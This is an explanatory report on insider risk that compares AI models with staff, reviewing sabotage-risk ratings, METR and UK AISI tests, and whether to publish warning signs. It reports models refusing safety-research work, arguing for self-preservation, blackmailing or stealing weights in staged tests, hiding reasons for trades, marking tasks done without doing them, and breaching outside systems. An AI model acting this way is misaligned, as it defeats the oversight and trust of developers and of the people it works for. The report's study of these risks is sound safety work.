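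PRODIGAL's combined ranking had a similar limit, even though its "assessors" were computer programs. It started from the cases that the detectors collectively scored as most unusual. Goldberg and colleagues report that the combination did poorly when the best detectors did. In November 2012, for example, the best detector had an AUC of 0.79 and the combination 0.75. Each month's best detector also tended to give results that differed from the consensus, and the combining method included it in only four of the 16 months.

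## How developers rate their own models as possible insiders

AI developers now let their models write code, run experiments and read internal documents, often with the same access as the engineers they work for. A model could use that access to leak, steal or sabotage, so developers have begun to assess this risk much as they might for a member of staff. Anthropic's published ratings of the risk range from "very low" to "low". These ratings depend heavily on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

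### The case for treating models like staff

If Reed gives a task to an AI agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, the agent may be able to access whatever Reed can. Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that security staff should apply what they know about people to such systems. An outsider can manipulate a model, as a handler manipulates a spy. A model can be harmful when it arrives or become so later, for instance after an update or after well-meaning developers have gradually changed its instructions. Access also tends to grow for both people and models, because employees keep old permissions when they change jobs and organisations give models access to a lot of data that they can process quickly.

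Martin and Mercer also describe the comparison's limits. Most vetting has no equivalent for a model, which has no debts or former employers. The nearest thing to a CV is a model card, which describes the model's purpose and test results, and the developer usually writes it. The threat of prison deters some employees, but it is unclear whether anyone could hold a model accountable. Psychologists have studied people for more than a century, but no comparable science of models exists.

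Intent is even harder to assess. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader used an insider tip despite knowing that its managers disapproved, then hid the reason for the trade from them. Martin and Mercer think its behaviour can be explained without any intention to deceive, because the model was following its instruction to make money. The company would be in the same legal trouble either way, but the explanation matters for predicting what the model will do, since behaviour that comes from the wording of an instruction may disappear, or get worse, when the wording changes.

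Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to treat models on sensitive networks much like staff with security clearances. The government would test models in the setting where they will work, keep checking them afterwards, and define in advance what behaviour would lead it to revoke a model's access. Pistillo and colleagues add that models may pose a greater risk than people because existing insider programmes mostly don't cover models. That gap exists, but most of the evidence they give that models would exploit it comes from experiments.

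### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) published the first detailed rating of this kind in October 2025, in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company's policy did not yet require such a report, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as practice for future obligations. The report took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), one of the report's writers.

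Anthropic claimed there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's own misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what the developer intended, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The claim does not cover cases where deliberate human wrongdoing plays the central part. It also does not mean that the model will behave well. A model that leaked a few documents every year could still deserve this rating if the leaks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe.

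Anthropic supported the claim with three narrower ones. The first is that Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. It sometimes got two-digit sums wrong and called software functions that did not exist. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose, because it had trained the model hard to perform well and earlier models had improved gradually in the same way.

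The second claim is that Opus 4 cannot reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks. In one of three tests, the model received an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and had to complete the secret one without getting caught. When set to write out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic was not confident that it had drawn out the model's best performance, so the test may understate what Opus 4 could do.

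The third claim is that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The main evidence is a pre-release audit, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes as the company's first detailed alignment assessment. The audit used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of conversation with people. In extreme staged situations, the model sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down, or to steal its own weights. But it nearly always did so openly, and Anthropic found no sign of persistent dangerous goals in ordinary use.

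Anthropic also tested its methods in two exercises where auditors examined models that researchers had trained to misbehave, and the auditors found the problem. This is like testing a company's monitoring by adding invented insiders to its computer records, and the value of both tests depends on how realistic the planted cases are.

### Nine routes to harm

Anthropic then considered nine ways sabotage could create the conditions for a catastrophe. For each, it judged how often the model would have to misbehave, how difficult the misbehaviour would be, and how much reassurance each kind of evidence gave. The table leaves out factors, such as the security of the model's weights, that apply to only some of the nine.

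| Route to harm | How often | Difficulty | Reassurance from the model's apparent goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work across safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage of a few important safety projects | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden security flaws that help later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupted training data for later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
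| Leaks that damage the developer | Low | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and operating independently | Low | High | Moderate | Strong |
| A lasting unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at another developer | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorted advice to a major government | High | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

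The three claims help rule out different routes. A difficult route requires long, competent and secret work, which is unlikely if the first two claims hold. A route that involves frequent misbehaviour requires a lasting goal, which is unlikely if the third holds. A leak requires neither such work nor a lasting goal, because a single simple act would be enough. Anthropic therefore named leaks as the route it could least rule out and the most likely to cause a significant incident, though it expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other routes.

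A small test of leaking shows how little a clean result can prove. Anthropic placed Opus 4 in 11 scenarios where it came across documents that appeared to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. It ran each scenario ten times, and the model leaked nothing in any of the 110 runs. If the true rate of leaking is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model leaks with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no leaks in 110 runs falls below 5% only when p is above about 2.7%. So the result is compatible with a model that leaks in one of every 40 such situations. If staff exposed the model to 1,000 similar situations a year, it would leak about 25 times. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation implies, because ten runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike.

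Anthropic reached its overall rating by judgement and gave no probability, because it did not think anyone understood the routes well enough for its staff to agree on a number. In this respect the report resembles a structured professional judgement of a person.

The report also says what would make its rating out of date. Nearly any new model needs at least a partial repeat of the audit. The rating would also come into doubt if a model failed less than half as often as Opus 4 on a sabotage test, or if it was used where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 still met the conditions for the rating but that two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, did not, so by the day of publication the rating no longer covered the company's latest models.

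### Where METR disagreed

METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but finds parts of Anthropic's reasoning possibly overconfident. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review and samples of test data. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. The final review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them.

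Anthropic argued that a model with bad motives would have to reason about them in writing, where someone would notice. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal might be simple enough to do without any written reasoning, and that training could have taught the model to do it. Training that penalizes a model for expressing bad motives could stop it from writing about them, but the model may still have them.

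This objection had some factual basis. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The second issue is that Opus 4 might recognise a test without saying so. In one part of its audit, Anthropic found clear signs of such awareness in about 5% of conversations, and saw little change in the model's behaviour in those cases. But that figure includes only conversations in which the model voiced its suspicion. The third issue is that Anthropic did not explain how it judged the difficulty of some routes, mainly sabotaging safety research and corrupting training data. The difficulty depends on a company's precautions, and METR thought current models might be capable of these actions if a company took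 none.

METR found the exercises with deliberately misaligned models less reassuring than Anthropic did, but treated this as a minor issue. The planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger, so catching it is weak evidence that auditors would notice something rare or subtle.

METR still accepted the conclusion, largely because of Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models. Its agreement therefore depends on limits that developers are working to remove. It also isn't a second independent rating, because METR started from Anthropic's own argument and evidence. METR managed to interview only one employee about the checklist answers, and Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication, though METR says this changed nothing. The correction about training is stronger evidence for the value of outside review than METR's agreement, because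 Anthropic had not found the problem itself.

### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) rates the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not the public could use the same models. This scope is broader than a review of one model's report, which cannot show what happens inside a company that uses several models, some of them unreleased.

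METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also shared confidential information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

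METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR's finding is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" rating, although it sounds much worse. METR judged whether agents could plausibly start something, whereas Anthropic judged how likely an older model was to contribute to a catastrophe. Similarly, Reed could plausibly walk out with a confidential document tomorrow, but the chance that he will cause a catastrophe is tiny. Anyone comparing model ratings first needs to check which question the assessor was answering.

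The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could withdraw unannounced until they approved the use of their confidential information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. They could also redact or anonymise confidential details, and METR flagged this only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A regulator therefore can't use the report to determine which of the four has the biggest problem. Most of these compromises would tend to soften the findings, so the conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible.

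### Tests for sabotage of safety research

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has directly tested models for one of Anthropic's nine routes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Another model played the user and simulated the computer system.

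The tasks involved work the models might object to. For example, a model might be asked to help produce training data that would make an AI less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions that AI was the model under test. The model could do the work properly, refuse, or quietly do it badly.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated judge flagged a small share of the runs, but people who read a sample of these found only false alarms. Usually the model had made a reasonable but not ideal choice.

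However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do the work, while Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 rarely did. In some refusals, the model defended the behaviour the research was meant to reduce, for instance by arguing that self-preservation can be valid. In others, it objected to taking part in its own training without human oversight. When Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 worked without a user, they also often marked tasks as complete without attempting them.

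An open refusal is not sabotage, because the researcher knows that the work has not been done. But refusals make a finding of "no sabotage" less informative. Suppose a model takes a test 100 times and never commits sabotage. By the same calculation as for leaks, its true rate could still be about 3%. If it refused in 60 of those runs, only 40 gave it a chance to sabotage the work, and the rate among tasks it accepts could be as high as 7%. The 7% figure matters more if staff tend to persuade a model to do work it first refused. One of the institute's researchers did this with Sonnet 4.5, which declined to help with a project until it was told why the research mattered.

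The remaining 40 runs may also understate the risk of sabotage. If a model refuses the research it objects to most, the runs it completes are those it had least reason to sabotage.

Souly and colleagues also measured how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
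| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. Models that did mention a test did not necessarily believe they were in one, and they often went on to treat the situation as real.

The institute had worked hard to make its simulations realistic, and when it asked models to tell simulated everyday coding tasks from real ones, the best was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much better at distinguishing the sabotage scenarios from everyday work, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. More realistic software would not fix this, but the problem would be smaller if companies really gave models such tasks, because a model might then treat real work as a possible test too and behave the same way in both.

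The results are therefore modest evidence that these four models do not readily sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues point out that the tests could have missed a model that waits until it is confident nobody will catch it.

### How the rating has changed

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4 in 2025 and used the same words in February 2026. In later system cards, it rated the overall risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 but "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026.

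The argument behind the rating started to change before the rating's wording did. In the pilot, the first of the three main claims was that the model was unreliable. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 instead begins with reasons to expect this kind of model to be safe, including experience with earlier models and the difficulty researchers have had deliberately producing subtly misaligned ones. The second claim is that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and its limited reliability now appears only as support for this claim.

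The text of that report also changed after outside review. METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one. For the February review, METR read five passages that the public version leaves out.

The pilot helps explain why the rating would rise. In it, Anthropic wrote that its models' limited abilities, their lack of dangerous goals, their similarity to earlier models and its monitoring, though incomplete, all supported its conclusion, and that weakening any one of these could increase the risk substantially. It also expected models in the fairly near future to be able to subvert many of its assessments. By 2026 the company thought its models might soon automate research, and a model that could do that would almost certainly be skilled enough for sabotage. As abilities improve, the rating has to rely more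 on evidence about goals, which is the evidence most affected if a model recognises that it is being tested.

We can't tell how much the risk rose between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, because nobody has attached numbers to "very low" and "low". Assessors who rate people often choose different levels for the same file, and the same could happen with models. The direction of the change is more informative than its size. Anthropic is rating its own product and has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, so a worse rating is more credible than a better one would be.

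The agent incidents of July 2026 are relevant to all these ratings. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The incidents show that models will sometimes take serious unauthorised action against real systems, though they don't refute a low rating of catastrophic risk, because none of them was a catastrophe. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. An agent can do this without a grudge or a long-term plan, so an audit that looked only for lasting dangerous goals could have missed it. Developers should separately rate how far a model will overstep its authority to complete an assigned task.

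### Testing a model and testing a person

A developer can repeat a test on a model as often as it likes. Copies of a model are also alike, so what the developer learns about one applies to the others, at least when they work under similar instructions. The developer may therefore need only one rating for 5,000 copies of a model, rather than the 5,000 separate ratings it would need for that many employees.

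Because copies of a model are so similar, they also share its faults. If one engineer in 1,000 is malicious, the company can dismiss that engineer, and the other 999 are no more dangerous than before. But if a model commits sabotage in one task out of 1,000, removing one copy doesn't help, because every copy has the same tendency. At 100,000 tasks a day, the company should expect about 100 acts of sabotage daily, though many might be trivial or fail.

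The acceptable rate of sabotage for a model may therefore have to be extremely low, and showing that a rate is that low takes many test runs. When a test finds no sabotage in n runs, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/n. To show that a model commits sabotage in fewer than one task in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without sabotage. If the model recognises the test, repeating it would not help, because more runs would only measure more precisely how the model behaves when it expects to be watched.

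People also behave well when they know someone is assessing them, as a spy might in a vetting interview, but an employer can compare the interview with years of ordinary work. Although a model may do more work in a week than an employee does in a career, developers have less of this evidence about their models because they replace them every few months.

Anthropic made such a comparison for Opus 4. Tests after its release mostly agreed with the original audit, but they found that in long conversations the model was more likely to encourage simulated users who seemed to have serious delusions than the first tests had suggested. This showed that a broad audit could miss a harmful tendency, though this one was unrelated to sabotage. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers. Such records would let a developer check whether the models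 it rated as riskier later caused more trouble. That is very hard to check for employees because so few of them ever do harm.

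## Whether publishing warning signs helps insiders avoid detection

Publishing general categories of warning signs probably gives a capable insider little that he could not already find in public lists. Exact scoring formulas and cut-offs deserve more protection, because people have manipulated scores once they knew how to calculate them. The evidence on how people adapt comes from studies of phone users, welfare claimants and polygraph tests, so it applies only loosely to AI developers.

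### The argument for secrecy

Delaney and colleagues warn that details of a company's defences against insiders could give a malicious insider "a roadmap". They note that companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, for the same reason. This argument holds for warning signs only if insiders read the list, can change the behaviour on it, and lose little by doing so.

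Many insiders may never read a published list of warning signs. Linwei Ding, for example, appeared at an investor conference, which he might have avoided if he had studied how companies catch thieves. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service is more likely to have read the literature, or to have a handler who has. But SOFIT, CISA's guide and the critical path are already public, so that person would learn something new only from company-specific details, such as the download size that triggers an alert.

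A confidential list is also hard to keep from insiders, because the managers and investigators who use it are insiders themselves. If 300 people at an AI developer have the list and one employee in 1,000 is malicious, the chance that at least one of the 300 is malicious is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

### Signs that are cheap or costly to change

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) examines the common claim that people will "game" any decision rule they can see. It distinguishes between indices, which people cannot alter, and signals, which they can alter with some effort or expense. A job applicant's height is an index. A promise to work hard is a signal, but any applicant can make one without effort or expense, so an employer learns very little from it.

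An engineer can't easily fake his level of access to model weights, because the company decides who has it. If he learns that his access raises his risk rating, he can lower the rating only by giving up the access, which would also make him less dangerous. He can much more easily change what he says about his employer.

The hardest signs to change are those that the harmful act itself produces. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software. Removing the link might get the message past a filter, but it would no longer serve its purpose. Similarly, a thief who knows that the company watches for weights leaving its storage still has to get them out.

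| Sign | Can an insider change it? | Likely effect of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Job and level of access | Hardly, because the company controls both | Almost no help to an insider |
| Traces of the act, such as weights leaving storage | Only at a cost to the plan | Little help, unless the company also reveals its alert levels |
| Undeclared outside work | Yes | Some people declare it, which lowers the risk |
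| Debts and other distress | Partly | Loyal staff have a reason to hide their problems |
| Complaints and anger | Easily | The sign loses value, and honest critics may go quiet |

Some changes in behaviour are welcome even if the motive is selfish. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a borrower who starts paying debts on time to improve her credit score probably becomes less likely to default. Similarly, an engineer who declares his start-up because he has read that undeclared businesses look suspicious lets the company deal with the conflict of interest.

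However, the signs that are hardest for an insider to avoid tend to appear late. A grievance may be visible months before a theft, while the movement of model weights may be visible only minutes before the company loses them. A company that relied entirely on traces of the act itself would have little time to respond.

### The theory of strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues developed a mathematical model of how people adapt to a known rule. One player, called Jury, publishes a rule f that gives each person +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The other player, Contestant, has features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses y to maximise:

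f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance, so Contestant changes features only if some way of being accepted costs less than 2. Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original features, so she has to anticipate these changes when designing the rule.

Suppose a company gives employees risk scores in whole points and wants to review everyone whose true score is 10 or more. Lowering a score by one point takes 0.5 units of effort, and avoiding review is worth 1.5 units to an employee but not 2. If the company announces the cut-off, an employee with 12 points will drop to 9, which takes 1.5 units. An employee with 13 would need 2 units, so he stays where he is. The company therefore misses everyone with a true score of 10, 11 or 12.

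The company could instead announce that it will review everyone who scores above 6. An employee with 10 points would then need 2 units of effort to avoid a review, which isn't worth it to him, so the company reviews him. Employees with 7, 8 or 9 points can still avoid a review with 1.5 units or less. The published rule now sorts everyone correctly, but harmless employees have to change innocent behaviour to avoid a review.

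The example assumes that avoiding a review is worth the same to everyone, which is a poor assumption for insiders. An honest employee saves herself an awkward conversation, while someone who plans to sell model weights might gain millions. If avoiding a review were worth 10 to the thief, he would be willing to lower his score by up to 19 points. With a cut-off low enough to catch him, the company would also have to review a great many harmless people. Only signs that are very hard to change are much use against a highly motivated insider.

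Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for designing good rules under some assumptions about how hard the rules are to game, but proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is probably intractable in general. A company is therefore unlikely to find a formula for the ideal list of warning signs to publish.

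The theory does not favour secrecy in general either. Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and people can work them out from decisions. Employees could learn some of the warning signs by noticing which colleagues the security team calls in. Hardt and colleagues accept, however, that good accuracy may sometimes require secrecy. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm benefits from revealing its algorithm, even though users respond strategically.

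### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows how their system works. The nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A leaked key is easy to replace, but replacing the whole system is slow and expensive.

Some defences against insiders still work when everyone knows about them. Two-person approval does, unless the two people conspire. Random audits do too, because insiders can know that audits happen without knowing which records will be inspected.

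A list of warning signs fits the principle less well because it has no real key. If an insider knows that a sign counts and can easily change it, keeping other parts of the method secret won't make that sign useful again. A confidential cut-off is a weak substitute for a key because an insider may be able to guess it roughly, even though the company can change it.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still useful for planning. A security team can ask how much protection would remain if a malicious employee had the complete list of warning signs. If the answer is almost none, the company is relying too heavily on those signs, whether or not it publishes them.

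### How people respond when they learn the rule

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment that tested how 1,557 people in Kenya adapted their behavior. A smartphone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them for behaving like a particular type of person. Some could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the rule the app used to guess.

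When participants knew the rule, standard prediction models became 23% less accurate on average. Models designed to account for how hard each behaviour was to change became only about 8% less accurate. For example, participants could change outgoing communication more easily than incoming, and simple averages more easily than complex patterns.

The experiment supports giving less weight to warning signs that insiders can easily avoid, and suggests that a well-designed rule can be published with a modest loss of effectiveness. But the participants were ordinary people earning small rewards. A trained insider with far more to gain might adapt more thoroughly, and would also risk prison if he failed.

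Björkegren and colleagues also describe the usual alternative, in which a company keeps its rule secret and updates it as people adapt. This works badly when feedback is slow or unreliable. An AI developer that discovers one theft in ten years would have almost no evidence for updating its list of warning signs.

Colombia's government interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0 to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) reports that the distribution of scores developed a sharp break exactly at 47 after local officials learned the scoring formula, some time after July 1997. The researchers also looked for places where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month, and 97% of these families scored below 47.

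Households had always known the questions, because they had to answer them, but the break appeared only after the formula became known. This is the best evidence here for publishing categories while keeping weights and cut-offs confidential. The comparison isn't perfect, because people were also learning during this period that being interviewed wasn't enough and they needed a low score.

Camacho and Conover focus on manipulation by local politicians who wanted votes and had influence over the assessment. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a manager who lowers a favoured engineer's rating. Keeping the cut-offs confidential would not stop a manager who knows them. The break at 47 was smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, which suggests that outside scrutiny limited the abuse.

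The National Academies found a realistic possibility that people could beat polygraph screening, the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported. The finding does not include a success rate. Cofone and Strandburg explain that the bodily reactions a polygraph measures are only loosely connected to lying, and that people can reportedly learn to control them with little effort. Greater secrecy would not have strengthened that connection.

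### The argument for publication

Colleagues can report warning signs only if they recognise them. If the intern who allegedly used Ding's badge in his absence had known this was a warning sign, they might have told someone. Similarly, financial regulators publish warning signs of money laundering so that bank staff know what to report.

A company can teach its staff the warning signs without publishing them, but the training also informs any malicious insiders among them. Once the company has trained everyone, publishing the same general categories adds little further risk from current employees.

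Publication also lets staff contest a rating. Unless Reed knows that the downloads counted against him, he can't explain that his manager told him to read the documents. Cofone and Strandburg make a similar point about an employer who prefers tall applicants for stacking shelves. A short applicant who learns this can't change her height, but she can point out that somebody has to fill the lower shelves.

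Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed or would prefer to hide. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that organisations can use fears of gaming to conceal bias and poor design. They propose that strong disparities between social groups should create a presumption in favour of more disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. A method that flags innocent foreign staff far more often than their innocent colleagues would be an obvious candidate for this presumption.

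Outside review can change a screening programme, though slowly, as the US Department of Energy's use of the polygraph shows. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) called the evidence on accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak". The department announced in April 2003 that it would continue screening staff anyway. In October 2006 it issued a rule ending polygraph screening without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Congress had directed the department to take the review into account.

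Outside testing does not require full publication, however. The National Academies' *Polygraph testing too flawed for security screening* recommends that an impartial organisation run much of the future research on detecting deception, as openly as national security allows. An AI developer could give independent researchers its formula under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish the results.

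Deterrence is a weaker reason to publish the list itself. A potential thief may give up if he expects the company to catch him, but the company can create that expectation by announcing that it logs and audits access to the weights, without revealing what the auditors look for.

### A simple model of the trade-off

Suppose technical checks catch a malicious insider with probability t, and colleagues' reports catch one with probability c. If the two work independently, an insider escapes only when both fail, so the chance of detection is:

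1 − (1 − t)(1 − c)

In an invented example with t = 0.4 and c = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Now suppose that publishing the signs raises c to 0.25 because colleagues know what to report, but lowers t because some insiders adapt.

| Situation | t | c | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs kept secret | 0.40 | 0.10 | 46% |
| Published, and insiders do not adapt | 0.40 | 0.25 | 55% |
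| Published, and insiders adapt a little | 0.35 | 0.25 | 51% |
| Published, break-even point | 0.28 | 0.25 | 46% |
| Published, and insiders adapt a lot | 0.20 | 0.25 | 40% |

Solving 1 − (1 − t) × 0.75 = 0.46 gives t = 0.28, so publication improves detection as long as technical checks still catch more than 28% of malicious insiders. Standard models in Kenya lost an average of 23% of their accuracy. If t fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.31, and publication would still improve detection slightly. But there is no reason to expect the same loss at an AI developer.

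The result depends heavily on how much colleagues' reporting improves. If c rose only to 0.15, technical checks would have to stay above about 0.36, leaving little room for insiders to adapt. A developer could get some evidence on this by training one group of staff to recognise the signs, leaving another untrained, and comparing how many in each group report a staged incident.

A company with strong technical checks has less to gain from publishing warning signs. If t starts at 0.8 and c again rises from 0.1 to 0.25, publishing helps detection only if t stays above 0.76. But if those checks detect traces of the act, publishing general categories of warning signs should barely affect them.

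The formula also assumes that colleagues and technical checks catch different people. If colleagues notice only careless insiders whom the logs would have exposed anyway, their reports do nothing to offset any fall in t. The case for publication is strongest for warning signs that computers can't detect, such as a colleague asking someone to break a security rule.

Better reporting can also mean that more innocent staff are reported, which the formula does not count. Suppose a company has five malicious and 4,995 innocent employees, and publication raises c from 0.1 to 0.25 and the share of innocent staff whom colleagues report from 1% to 3%. Colleagues would then report an average of 0.75 more malicious employees and about 100 more innocent ones. Training should therefore teach staff to report specific conduct, such as someone asking to borrow a badge, and not a colleague's mood or nationality.

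Deterrence would strengthen the case for publication. If publishing the signs also persuaded one in ten would-be thieves not to try, fewer thieves would escape as long as t stayed above 0.20.

### What to tell whom

Cofone and Strandburg's 2026 article recommends disclosing information gradually, partially, through an intermediary, or only to selected audiences. Their earlier article notes that banks and credit bureaus already reveal which factors they consider but not the exact weights. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a related kind of partial disclosure, in which an organisation reveals a set of possible rules that includes the real one. Choosing the best set is NP-hard in general.

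An AI developer could divide its information as follows.

| Information | Who should get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of warning sign, and conduct that never counts, such as legally protected reports | The public | Staff know what to report, and whistleblowers know where they stand |
| Agreement between assessors, and false alarm rates for large groups | The public | Outsiders can judge whether the method is consistent and fair |
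| Reasons for an individual's rating | The employee, before the company acts on the rating, unless this would endanger an investigation | The employee can correct mistakes |
| Weights, cut-offs and alert levels | The security team and independent testers | Insiders could use them to adjust their behaviour |
| Gaps in monitoring, and results of simulated insider attacks | The security team and a regulator | They show where the defences fail |

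Reliability figures are among the safest things to publish, because a thief cannot learn what to change from the fact that two assessors often disagree about files like Reed's. Detection rates are more sensitive, because a thief who learns that simulated attacks usually succeed may decide to try. A developer could report detection rates to a regulator in the confidential filing that Delaney and colleagues propose, though they warn that such reports are useful only if regulators can assess them.

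Developers could also share some details with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in *FMF Information Sharing* that its member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The threats include attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, so the agreement might cover methods that insiders have used. But if developers also shared the names of suspected employees, a false alarm could shut an engineer out of jobs across the industry.

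If a company publishes the categories of warning signs but keeps the details secret, a determined insider will know the categories. For most companies this is still better than complete secrecy, because staff and outsiders get much of the benefit of publication while the company withholds the details that would most help an insider adjust their behaviour. A company whose method would stop working once people knew the categories should fix the method before publishing them.

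### When the insider is an AI model

Published text can end up in AI training data, so a model may have learned a list of warning signs without anyone giving it the list. An agent with web access can also look one up. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider this when deciding what to leave out of public reports, though they note that it is generally easier to control what AI systems see.

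Lists of warning signs written for people would be of little use to a model. Descriptions of how a developer monitors its agents are more sensitive. So are the exact scenarios it uses to test them, because a model that has seen a scenario may recognise the test. Reading such a description could help a model that already tends to cause harm, though it does not give a model a reason to do so.

Even if a company keeps the details off the internet, its own agents may be able to read them. For example, an agent that works for an investigator may be able to open the same files as the investigator, including the alert levels for agents. Developers should store those files where the agents they monitor have no access, and keep the files out of training data.
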